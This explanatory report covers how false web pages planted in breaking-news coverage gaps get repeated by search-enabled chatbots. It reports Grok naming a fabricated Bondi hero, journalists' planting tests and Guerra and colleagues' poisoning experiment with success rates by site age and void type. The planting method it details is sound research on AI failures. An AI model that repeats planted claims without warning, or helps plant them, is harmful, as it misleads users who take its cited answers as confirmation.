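In the Las Vegas case, people saw the 4chan threads on Google after searching for the man's name, so most had presumably heard the rumour and wanted to check it. Media-literacy courses commonly recommend this kind of checking. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested the advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* and found that searching could make people more likely to believe false information.

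Researchers ran five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. On each selection day, they took the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, without knowing which would prove false. Professional fact-checkers rated the articles, and the most common rating decided whether each one counted as "true" or "false or misleading". In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched online before judging an article and another did not. In the other three, each person judged an article, searched online, and judged it again.

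| Study | When people judged the false articles | Judgements | Rise in the share calling them true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 3 to 6 months later, same articles as study 2 | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Within 72 hours, COVID-19 articles only | 772 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Within 72 hours, with searches recorded | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

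The relative increases in the first four studies were between 18% and 22%. In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

Study 5 suggests why. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. Among those searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to a news source that NewsGuard rated as unreliable, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues note that this is a correlation. People who saw unreliable sites may have differed from the others in ways that also made them easier to convince.

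The wording of a query strongly affected whether unreliable sources appeared. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. Of those, 77% returned at least one unreliable source in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of those results were the original article, but with it excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it returned no unreliable results, while 63% of those with the full phrase did. Searching for a copied headline probably leads to pages that share the article's vocabulary, and often its source.

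Recency explains little of the average result. Fact-checks take days to appear, and four of the studies tested people before then. But study 3 used the same articles months later, with new participants, and found nearly the same effect as study 2. The half-point difference is far too small to be meaningful. It seems more likely that many of these articles made claims that reliable outlets never addressed, even months later.

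This limits what we can learn from the experiments about breaking news, because coverage gaps usually close. Aslett and colleagues did not test articles about such events separately. Their results make it plausible that people who check a rumour during the gap come away more convinced of it, but we cannot tell from study 3 how quickly that effect would fade once reliable reports arrived.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 in study 5, so part of the effect may be that finding anything on a subject makes a story seem more credible. The rise was larger for true articles from low-quality sites than for those from mainstream ones, which benefits a small newsroom with a real scoop. The effect is also less certain because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would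 still have been labelled false if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but lost statistical significance in two of the four studies they rechecked.

A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, and their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The low starting score may help explain the drop, because people who already doubt a claim probably search for different things from people who half believe it. The abundance of good material about the pandemic seems a weaker explanation, since study 4 was also about COVID-19 and found that belief rose.

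## How a chatbot with web search repeats a planted page

Suppose a bystander stops a gunman, and a few hours later a user asks a chatbot about a name that people online are giving the bystander. The name is invented, and the only page containing it was planted.

### One question, step by step

The model first determines whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who use the company's model Claude, lists recent events among the things that prompt a search and established facts among those that don't. Without a search, nothing published since the model's training can affect the answer, including the planted page, so the model may confuse the attack with an older one. Claude also generally doesn't search when asked to analyze text already in the conversation. If a user pastes in a false article and asks about it, Claude may therefore repeat its claims without running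 a search that could contradict them.

If the model searches, it writes its own queries. In an example from Google, its model Gemini is asked "Who won the euro 2024?" and searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". OpenAI says ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider. The wording of a query affects what the model finds. A search for the man who disarmed the gunman may find a news report with his real name, but a search for the invented name will find only the planted page, because careful reporters had no reason to mention that name. The model could try both, but Anthropic says it usually takes one to three searches to look up a single fact.

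The search engine then returns a ranked list, which gives Claude each page's address, title, content and date of last update. It doesn't include how long the site has existed, who links to it or whether it corrects its errors. A model may recognise a famous newspaper's address from its training, but it can't recognise a site that first appeared this afternoon. If a search matches nothing, the empty list gives Claude a good reason to answer that it found no information, but a single planted page removes that signal.

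Next, the model selects what to use. Recent versions of Claude can write and run a short program that filters the results and passes only the relevant parts to the model. In a search for the invented name, the planted page is by far the most relevant result. The filter could easily discard the loosely related pages around it, which might have shown how little the search had found. Anthropic presents the filter as a way to avoid processing irrelevant text, and doesn't report whether it makes false pages more or less likely to reach the model.

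Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches links. If several pages disagree, it has to choose between them or report the conflict, but if there is only one page, it has no conflict to report. Gemini's citations link a particular stretch of the answer to a particular page, and Claude's include up to 150 characters of the source. Readers can use these citations to check that the page contains the claim, but a planted page does contain it, so this check won't show that the claim is false.

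Guerra and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. The answer may repeat a page's content and link to it ("cited"), repeat the content without a link ("used"), link to the page without repeating its content ("listed"), or do neither ("absent"). In their tests, when a planted page got into an answer, it was "cited" about nine times in ten. A false answer therefore usually comes with a source, so a link doesn't show that the answer is sound.

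### What the reader no longer sees

An ordinary web search for the invented name might return an unfamiliar news site, a few forum posts and some pages about other people with the same surname, but nothing from the big outlets covering the attack. If anyone had disputed the name, a headline saying so might appear just below the false one. A chatbot usually links only to the pages that contributed to its answer, so the reader can miss both clues.

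The number of pages that chatbots cite varies widely. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed 651 queries over three months and found that ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Most of ChatGPT's citations went to companies' own websites, so the queries were probably more about products than news. But in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), Perplexity cited the most sources of the three systems compared. The counts presumably depend on the chatbot's version and how the researchers accessed it.

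The second study also estimated how much each cited page influenced the answer. The average was 0.27 for ChatGPT and about 0.06 for both Google and Perplexity. The measure is a rough proxy, but it suggests that one false page could supply much of a ChatGPT answer and less of a Gemini answer that cites ten sources. However, citing ten sources offers little protection if several are copies of the same story.

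Few readers will open the links to check. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chapekis and Lieb, in which people clicked a link in an AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary.

For everyday questions, chatbots seem to cite sources about as good as a search engine's. *SourceBench* (2026) scored the quality of the pages that different systems cited. GPT-5 scored 89.1 overall, Google's ordinary search results scored 79.9, and most of the other chatbots were within a few points of Google. In a coverage gap, however, there may be no good page to cite.

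### Do models prefer newer text?

Search engines favour newer text for recent events. If language models do too, a planted page could benefit twice, once in the search ranking and again when the model selects its sources.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the model rank the passages again. Only the dates were new, so a model that judged relevance by content should have produced much the same ranking.

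Every model moved passages with newer dates towards the top. The average date of the top ten passages shifted 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected.

These shifts are small compared with the maximum possible. Sorting the passages by date alone would have made the top ten passages 90 years newer, and the largest average shift was about 5% of that. The design also exaggerates the effect somewhat. The top passages started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, would have made the top ten newer.

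A second experiment more closely resembles the choice between a planted page and a true one. The researchers took pairs of passages that human judges had rated as equally relevant and asked four of the models which was more relevant. They then dated the model's choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. The least affected model switched its choice in 8.9% of pairs on average, and the most affected in 25.2%. The date usually didn't change the choice, but it did often enough to matter when two pages are otherwise evenly matched.

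*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models invented evidence that supported incompatible conclusions, and found that they followed recency more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. Defences that only label a source as doubtful may therefore work poorly. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave models two conflicting versions of a text and kept the wording and revision dates fixed. Changing each version's stated collection date was enough to redirect the models' answers.

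A preference for new pages is harder to see in everyday use. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the median age of a page when cited was 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. Both systems therefore regularly cite old pages, though these ages don't measure preference because they depend on the questions asked and on which pages exist.

These findings may not apply to breaking news. Fang and colleagues used dates years or decades apart, tested models that are now several generations old, and left the effect of smaller differences to future work. In a coverage gap, all the pages about the event are a few hours old. A preference for recent text would favor them over older pages about the town, even if the planted page is the only one about the event. But once a newsroom publishes a correction, that page is the newer one. The same preference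 could then help end the false answers, if models notice differences of a few hours at all.

### Bondi Beach, 14 December 2025

Two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney on a Sunday evening and killed 15 people. A video showed a bystander creeping up on one of them from behind a parked car and wrestling his gun away. The bystander was Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner who had come to Australia from Syria. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced a false name for him, "Edward Crabtree", to a site called The Daily, at thedailyaus.world. Its article described Crabtree, who does not appear to exist, as a 43-year-old IT professional and quoted an exclusive interview from his hospital bed.

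Someone had registered the site's address the same day. DW's *Fact check* (2025) says this happened "just hours after the attack", while most other accounts give only the date. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. It concentrates on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers publicly when X users tag it in a post. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, worked out when reliable reports became available. The table combines these accounts, using Sydney time.

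| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, about 6.40 p.m. | The attack begins | Atkinson, from a police statement |
| About 6.45 p.m. | Ahmed disarms one of the gunmen | Indicator |
| About 7.45 p.m. | The video is circulating on X | Indicator |
| 9.46 p.m. or earlier | Someone posts the Crabtree article on X | Startup Daily |
| By about 11 p.m. | The television network 7News has named Ahmed, and experts have called the site fake | Indicator |
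| Monday, 12.20 a.m. | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at a Canberra think tank, debunks the article on X | Startup Daily |
| 12.25 a.m. | Grok names Crabtree as the hero | Startup Daily |
| Over the next hour or so | Grok repeats the name to several users | Startup Daily |
| Later that night | Grok's answers offer both names, then call the Crabtree story fake | Startup Daily |
| About 4 a.m. | Grok names Crabtree again | Startup Daily |

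Startup Daily says 9.46 p.m. was less than three hours after the attack began, but it was slightly more than three hours after the police's time of 6.40. If DW is right about the registration, whoever made the site set it up and published the article within about three hours.

Grok's first known false answer came more than an hour after 7News had named the real man, so the coverage gap had probably closed for anyone asking who had disarmed the gunman. Users' questions help explain the error. In one case, a user replied to a viral post about Ahmed by claiming that the man was really Crabtree, then asked Grok who Edward Crabtree was. News reports about Ahmed would not have contained that name. For that query, the gap closed only when someone published a page or post that mentioned the false name to reject it, and few people had done so by midnight.

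Search may not have been the only way the false name reached Grok. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found that Grok first gave the hero's correct name, then gave the false one after a second user fed it the contents of the fake article. Other users tried the same thing with varying success. xAI didn't explain, and answered the magazine's questions with "Legacy Media Lies", apparently an automatic reply. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the false answers came from a search, from text in the conversation or from other posts on X.

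A chatbot writes each answer afresh from the conversation and any new search results, so giving one user a corrected answer doesn't automatically correct the answer the next user gets.

Grok also made mistakes that did not come from a planted page. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that Grok described the genuine video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree.

#### Signs that a careful reader could have caught

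The Crabtree article was a careless forgery. It put the start of the attack at 2.47 p.m. on Saturday, more than a day too early. It said Crabtree pinned the gunman to the ground, but the video showed Ahmed pointing the gun at the gunman, who walked away. It also placed a former police commissioner at a press conference as though she still held the job. Many of the site's links were dead, and Atkinson found that the other news stories all led to a single page about carbon emissions. Schenk reports in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* that the supposed reporter's photograph and the pictures beside the related stories changed whenever someone refreshed the page.

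The site's address imitated that of The Daily Aus, a real outlet. Several people noticed the copycat and messaged the outlet about it, according to its article *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation*.

People who read only Grok's answers saw almost none of these signs. The answers never linked to their source and rarely named it. The first known answer was more plausible than the article it summarized because it lacked the article's most obvious mistake. It dated the attack to 14 December, which was the Sunday.

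Schenk searched Google News for "Edward Crabtree" and "Bondi" and found only fact checks, stories that mentioned Ahmed and a report about Grok's error. This isn't a fair comparison with Grok, because Google News draws on a narrower range of sites and Schenk searched after other fact-checkers had published. Schenk's own article was online by 9.11 a.m. on Monday, nearly nine hours after Grok's first false answer.

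The chatbot probably wasn't the main way the story spread. One post on X naming Crabtree had more than 2,000 reposts, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*. DW found another, with more than 80,000 views, that called Crabtree a fruit shop owner, which was the real man's occupation. Startup Daily doubts that Grok's answers travelled far and thinks people mostly used them to support what they already believed. That is still harmful, because a chatbot's reply can look like independent confirmation when it only repeats the claim.

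Nobody has publicly established who made the site or why. The registration details led to a privacy service in Iceland, which told Information Age that it could not access the registrant's contact details. The Icelandic address is therefore not evidence of where the maker was.

### A false page with no event behind it

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily a false claim could get into a chatbot's answers. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. It reported the results of a South Dakota championship that had never taken place, with Germain in first place. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking, though Claude reportedly was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the result.

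The chatbots must have found the page by searching, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, because training is far too slow to explain the result. They had almost nothing else to find because interest in the subject was very low. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for it showed a flat line.

Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the page denying that it was, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat the claim more seriously. If that impression is right, the models were relying partly on the page's own assurance that it was true, which is not evidence. But Germain was judging from a handful of answers, and chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

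Claude's result is hard to interpret for the same reason. We don't know how often Germain asked Claude, or whether Claude rejected the page or never found it. One success on a silly topic doesn't show that Claude would avoid repeating a plausible false story about an attack.

In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second invented page, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer typed in the query during the conversation, Google's AI Overview repeated the made-up officers' names. By then the BBC had published Germain's exposé, and Google and OpenAI had told him they were working on the problem.

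Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain by publishing a page about a later contest, with herself as the winner, but a chatbot went on naming him. A simple preference for newer text would have favoured her page. Germain guesses that his own page had a head start and gained support from his BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, even a debunking can strengthen a planted claim, much as Newsweek's headline did after the Sutherland Springs shooting, and coverage by other sites can make a false page harder to displace.

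The test doesn't show exactly how fast the attack works. "Within 24 hours" is an upper limit, and the chatbots may have been able to find the page much sooner. The difference matters for breaking news because interest fades quickly. In the invented example used earlier, where searches halve every six hours, only about 6% of them are still to come after a day. Germain also used an existing personal website, while thedailyaus.world was a few hours old, and a search engine may take longer to find a new site. The Bondi case doesn't show how long that takes either. Grok repeated the Crabtree story less than three hours after the article's first known appearance on X, but users had given it the name and even the text, so it may not have needed a search engine.

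## What experiments and live tests have measured

Germain got a false page into chatbots' answers within 24 hours, but one page on a silly subject can't show how often such pages succeed or what their success depends on. Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi published a controlled experiment on these questions in October 2026.

### One false page for each of 56 claims

Two of the researchers drafted 90 invented claims. The others rejected any that could do harm or that the web already covered, which left 56 about business, health, law, politics and technology. Each of Golebiewski and boyd's five types of data void had ten to twelve claims. For the breaking-news voids, the researchers attached invented claims to real, recent events, such as the claim that small aircraft are always red to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. For the problematic queries, they used conspiracy theories,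 such as that governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas.

Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other 6 to similar real concepts. The researchers then published one page for each claim. They put 20 pages on an established site more than six years old ("high visibility"), 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google ("medium"), and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to find on their own ("low").

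Researchers asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of 56 claims, once each in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, for a total of 504 responses. They counted a response as a success if it repeated the planted content or linked to the page containing it.

This happened in 156 responses, or 31.0%. Visibility made the biggest difference. The success rate was 56% for pages on the established site, 29% for those on the new sites submitted to Google, and zero for the remaining, low-visibility pages. Excluding the low-visibility pages raises the overall rate to 42.3%. Search engines had probably never indexed those pages, so the zero doesn't show that chatbots distrust obscure sites. The established site had age, reputation and links, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

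Success also varied by type of void. The table adds up the results that Guerra and colleagues give for each claim.

| Type of void | Claims | Responses with planted content | Share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 | 49% | 3.57 |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33 of 99 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 | 29% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 | 27% | 0.74 |
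| Problematic queries (conspiracy theories) | 11 | 19 of 99 | 19% | 0.29 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. An odds ratio multiplies those odds. If the average void had a 25% chance of success, the ratio of 3.57 would raise the chance to about 54% for breaking news, which is about 2.2 times the average rather than 3.57 times. The ratio of 0.29 would lower it to about 9% for a conspiracy theory. Each ratio compares one type with the average across all five, after allowing for the site, the chatbot, the tone and the subject. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference from that average, and the three ratios in the middle of the table are too close to 1 to be statistically distinguishable from it.

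Breaking news is probably easier to exploit than the average void, but how much easier is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.6 to 8.2. The estimate rests on only ten claims, and successes per claim ranged from none to all of nine responses. The claim that succeeded every time was that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding. Guerra and colleagues suggest that chatbots favour recent pages tied to a real event and become more cautious when a question sounds like a conspiracy theory, but they tested neither explanation.

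### What difference the user can make

Choosing another chatbot made no reliable difference overall. Gemini's success rate, from the attacker's point of view, was 33%, and the other two chatbots' was 30%. But these averages conceal a large difference between sites:

| Chatbot | Established site | New sites submitted to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% |
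| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% |

Gemini was the most vulnerable of the three chatbots to a page on an old site and the least vulnerable to one on a new site. The statistical analysis treated chatbot and visibility as separate factors, so it could not detect this pattern. If the pattern is real, the choice of chatbot may matter quite a lot to someone asking about a story on a new site, like the one that named Edward Crabtree after the Bondi attack.

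Sceptical wording also had no reliable effect on how often planted content appeared. It appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, and differences of that size could be chance. The researchers could rule out that any tone doubled or halved the odds compared with the average tone, but not smaller effects.

Sceptical questions did draw more warnings. Of the 149 responses that repeated planted content, only 40 (26.8%) expressed any doubt, even counting mild hedges such as "not yet confirmed". The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Overall, 25% of all neutral questions produced an answer that repeated the false claim without expressing doubt, compared with 15% of sceptical ones. Asking sceptically still helped, mainly because the chatbot was more likely to attach a warning to the false answer.

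The odds that a chatbot would add a warning were about twice as high for breaking-news claims as the average. Chatbots may have some ability to detect that recent claims are unreliable, but they usually repeated them without a warning.

### Twenty-five days after publication

These results come from a single day, 25 days after the pages went up. Google had indexed the pages on the established site and the submitted ones within 48 hours. The researchers started asking questions after the AI companies' own crawlers had visited the established site, which took ten days. They repeated the questions daily until each chatbot's outcomes matched those of the previous run for more than 80% of the claims.

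The planted pages took at most 48 hours to become findable, and may have taken less. In the invented example used earlier, where searches halve every six hours, only about 0.4% of searches are still to come after 48 hours, so hardly anyone would see a page during a breaking event if it always took that long to become findable. Nobody asked the chatbots about these pages in the first ten days, so they might have repeated the claims well before then. Germain's result suggests that chatbots can repeat claims that quickly. The ten-day wait for AI crawlers may not delay a chatbot that gets its pages from a search engine that has already indexed them.

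Reliable coverage also never filled the gaps in this experiment. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose mostly trade fairs, conferences and other harmless events, and newsrooms were unlikely to investigate planted claims such as that small aircraft are always red. The experiment therefore estimates p, the chance of a false answer in the exposure formula, when nothing contradicts the planted page. This is good evidence that an attacker can exploit a breaking-news void. But the experiment doesn't measure when a planted page becomes findable or whether reliable reports appear first, so it provides no evidence about what happens when those reports arrive within a few hours.

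One claim came closer to testing the effect of news coverage. The researchers attached a nonsensical story about an acrylic-nails company to the Jeffrey Epstein case, which the press was covering heavily. The story appeared in one of nine responses (11.1%), perhaps because the many real reports crowded out the planted page. However, a claim about biodegradable plastic, attached to a little-noticed meeting on renewable energy, also appeared in one of nine, and a claim about a fictional company and Singapore's budget appeared in eight of nine. All three planted pages had the same visibility. Because results varied so much between claims, a single case can only hint at the effect of coverage.

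A real attack might also be more effective than these pages were. Guerra and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they published only one page per claim, and several pages that agreed could look like corroboration.

### How well chatbots answer questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on questions for which a reliable report did exist. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top articles from six regional BBC News services and had an AI model write 25 multiple-choice questions from each service's articles. The questions had five options and asked for details such as a figure, a place or the source of a statement. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search turned on, for a total of 12,600 answers.

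| Chatbot | All languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are high scores for events that could not have been in any model's training data. When the researchers turned web search off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing would have scored 20%. Once a newsroom has reported a fact, a chatbot can usually find it the same day, and it doesn't need access to the original article. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, so they must have found most of the answers elsewhere.

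The scores would be lower for the open questions that people usually ask. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions with and without the list of answers, and accuracy dropped from 87% with the list to about 71% without it. The BBC is also easier to find than most news outlets, so a chatbot may take longer to pick up a fact that only a small local paper has reported.

The chatbots' accuracy averaged 91.3% in English, 90.0% in Turkish, 89.9% in Russian, 89.2% in Arabic and 88.9% in French, but only 79.3% in Hindi, the worst language for every chatbot. They wrote Hindi fluently, but their searches often led them to English pages with different details. The site cited most for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, but GPT-5 found a different source and answered 10%.

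Some of the difference has other causes. The Hindi service ran more local stories, which chatbots handled worse in every language, and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English. Still, it seems likely that a coverage gap can remain for people who ask about an event in Hindi after it has closed for those who ask in English.

### Finding the right page and choosing between pages

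The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in all. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort these by cause. The chatbot failed to find relevant material in 38.8% of cases, and in 32.7% it answered from a related page with different details. Retrieval therefore accounted for 71.5% of the errors. The chatbot found the right source but misread it in only 3.3% of cases. All three AI models agreed on the cause of just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

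If that is right, chatbots report quite faithfully whatever page they find. They would be accurate when they find a BBC article or a decent substitute, but would also repeat an attacker's false claims when the attacker's page is the only one they can find.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about facts that change. They examined the failures of the best two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the main weakness was in handling conflicting information. These models had often found all the pages they needed but answered incorrectly because other pages conflicted with them.

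The two findings are compatible because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Suzgun and colleagues asked about details in a fresh article, where the main difficulty is finding a page with the right detail. Hu and colleagues included questions that other researchers had revised until leading models consistently failed them. A breaking event probably produces both problems in turn. At first, there is no reliable page for a chatbot to find. Once a newsroom has published, the chatbot may find both the report and the planted page and have to choose between them.

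Hu and colleagues also tested that choice directly. They gave a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, a fixed set of documents that always included the ones with the right answer, and varied the others.

| Documents given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only those with the right answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6% |
| With falsely re-dated and fabricated pages added as well | 43.1% |
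| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The model handled outdated pages fairly well, but adding false pages lowered its accuracy by 28 to 37 points compared with giving it only the correct documents. It relied heavily on labels such as web addresses and dates. Swapping the addresses of the true and false documents without changing their text lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping dates between the true and outdated documents lowered it by 7.3 points. The false pages had obviously suspicious addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. An address that imitated a real outlet's would be less useful to the model for identifying a false page.

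The researchers also tried having the model judge each document's relevance and reliability before answering. With the false pages present and their addresses visible, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. But it lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so it isn't a dependable fix.

These results suggest that chatbots can keep giving false answers after a reliable report becomes findable, as Grok did after the Bondi attack. It is unclear how much the chance of a false answer drops at that point, because the researchers chose the mix of documents themselves and asked about facts that change over days or weeks, more slowly than facts change on the first evening of a news story.

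### Questions that assume the false claim

Someone who has read that Edward Crabtree disarmed the Bondi gunman asks a chatbot who Crabtree is, or how he is recovering, because they think they already know who disarmed the gunman. They word their question as if the planted story were true, and they can't easily word it more neutrally because they don't know which part is false.

Guerra and colleagues therefore included the terms of the planted claim in every question. In their illustration, a parent who has heard about an invented supplement called Ulvexa asks whether Ulvexa is safe for children, rather than which supplements are safe in general. The 31.0% success rate thus applies to people who have already encountered the claim, and is weak evidence about everyone else who asks about the event. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the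 rate rose from 31% to 39%. The increase is modest and the sample small, but the result suggests that people who have absorbed more of a false story are more likely to have it repeated to them.

In a separate four-day test, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions drawn from the BBC's American and Canadian coverage so that each question contained a false assumption. One said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, when in fact his father, the civil-rights leader, had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and didn't mention that he was alive. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), two of the researchers point out that ordinary users make this kind of mistake all the time, by misremembering names, mixing up events or accepting a disputed claim.

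Four chatbots each answered 100 altered questions. On unaltered questions, they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | False assumption noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The fall in correct answers makes the chatbots look worse than they would to a user. To get an altered question right, a chatbot had to choose a sixth option, which was to decline to pick any of the others. Claude often pointed out the mistake but then picked one of the other options, which counted as wrong even though anyone who read the whole response would have seen the correction. The second column is a better guide to what happens when someone asks about a planted claim. By that measure, the chatbots still missed the false assumption between 20% and 64% of the time.

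Suzgun and colleagues call their altered questions "suggestive probes" because they used a small sample, one method of alteration, and only English. Companies have since released newer models, so the ranking of the chatbots may have changed.

In the BBC test, reliable reports contradicted the false assumptions, and nobody had published pages to support them. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, published pages supported the false claims and no reliable reports contradicted them. During a real coverage gap, a user may ask a question that assumes a false claim when a planted page supports it and the first reliable reports are only starting to appear. None of these studies measured that combination. Chatbots would probably miss more false claims in that situation than they did in the BBC test, because the planted page would seem to confirm what the user had said.

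One remedy is to have the chatbot check a question's assumptions before answering it. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several methods and models and found that those that caught more false assumptions generally rejected more true ones as well. In one set of simple factual statements, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false ones but accepted only 76% of the true ones.

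Wang and colleagues also read 100 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and judged that about 13% contained a false assumption. If 130 of 1,000 questions contained one, a chatbot with Gemini's error rates would catch about 122 of them and wrongly dispute true assumptions in about 206 of the other 870.

People asking about a rumour are presumably more likely to make false assumptions, so the check would be more useful for them. But in the first hours after an event, true claims often lack support online too. Before 7News named Ahmed al Ahmed, a chatbot that rejected every name it couldn't confirm might well have rejected both his name and Crabtree's.

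## How state influence operations use gaps in coverage

Thomas Germain planted a false claim in chatbots' answers with a single web page. A government can pay people to plant pages all year and set up websites and accounts before anything happens. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shape opinion, and many respond to news events. In a March 2026 report, the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counted 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025. Specific events, especially breaking news and elections, triggered nearly half of them. The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the rest unattributed, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese channels.

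### Storm-1516 and its ready-made newspapers

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation active since at least August 2023. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 campaigns in a 2025 report from its parent body, the SGDSN. Most falsely accused politicians of crimes or extravagant purchases. Thirty-five of the campaigns attacked Ukraine, and at least 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

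The operation draws on a stock of websites. By March 2025, VIGINUM had linked at least 293 past and present sites to a network run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. Many pose as news outlets, and some reuse the names of old local papers. AI tools fill them with reworded versions of real news articles, so a site can look like a working newspaper before it publishes its first false story. The EEAS counted 453 Storm-1516 sites in its March 2026 report.

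Influence operations can involve elaborate preparation. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a fake news site that used a real reporter's stolen name and photograph on a story accusing President Macron of links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The operators had already published 91 fake articles under the same name. The site went offline later that day, after the story had received more than a million views.

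A waiting site may also be retrieved more often than a new one. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, pages on an established site got into answers about twice as often as pages on new sites submitted to Google. Dougan's sites have been online for some time but probably have few genuine links, so it isn't clear how much of that advantage they would have.

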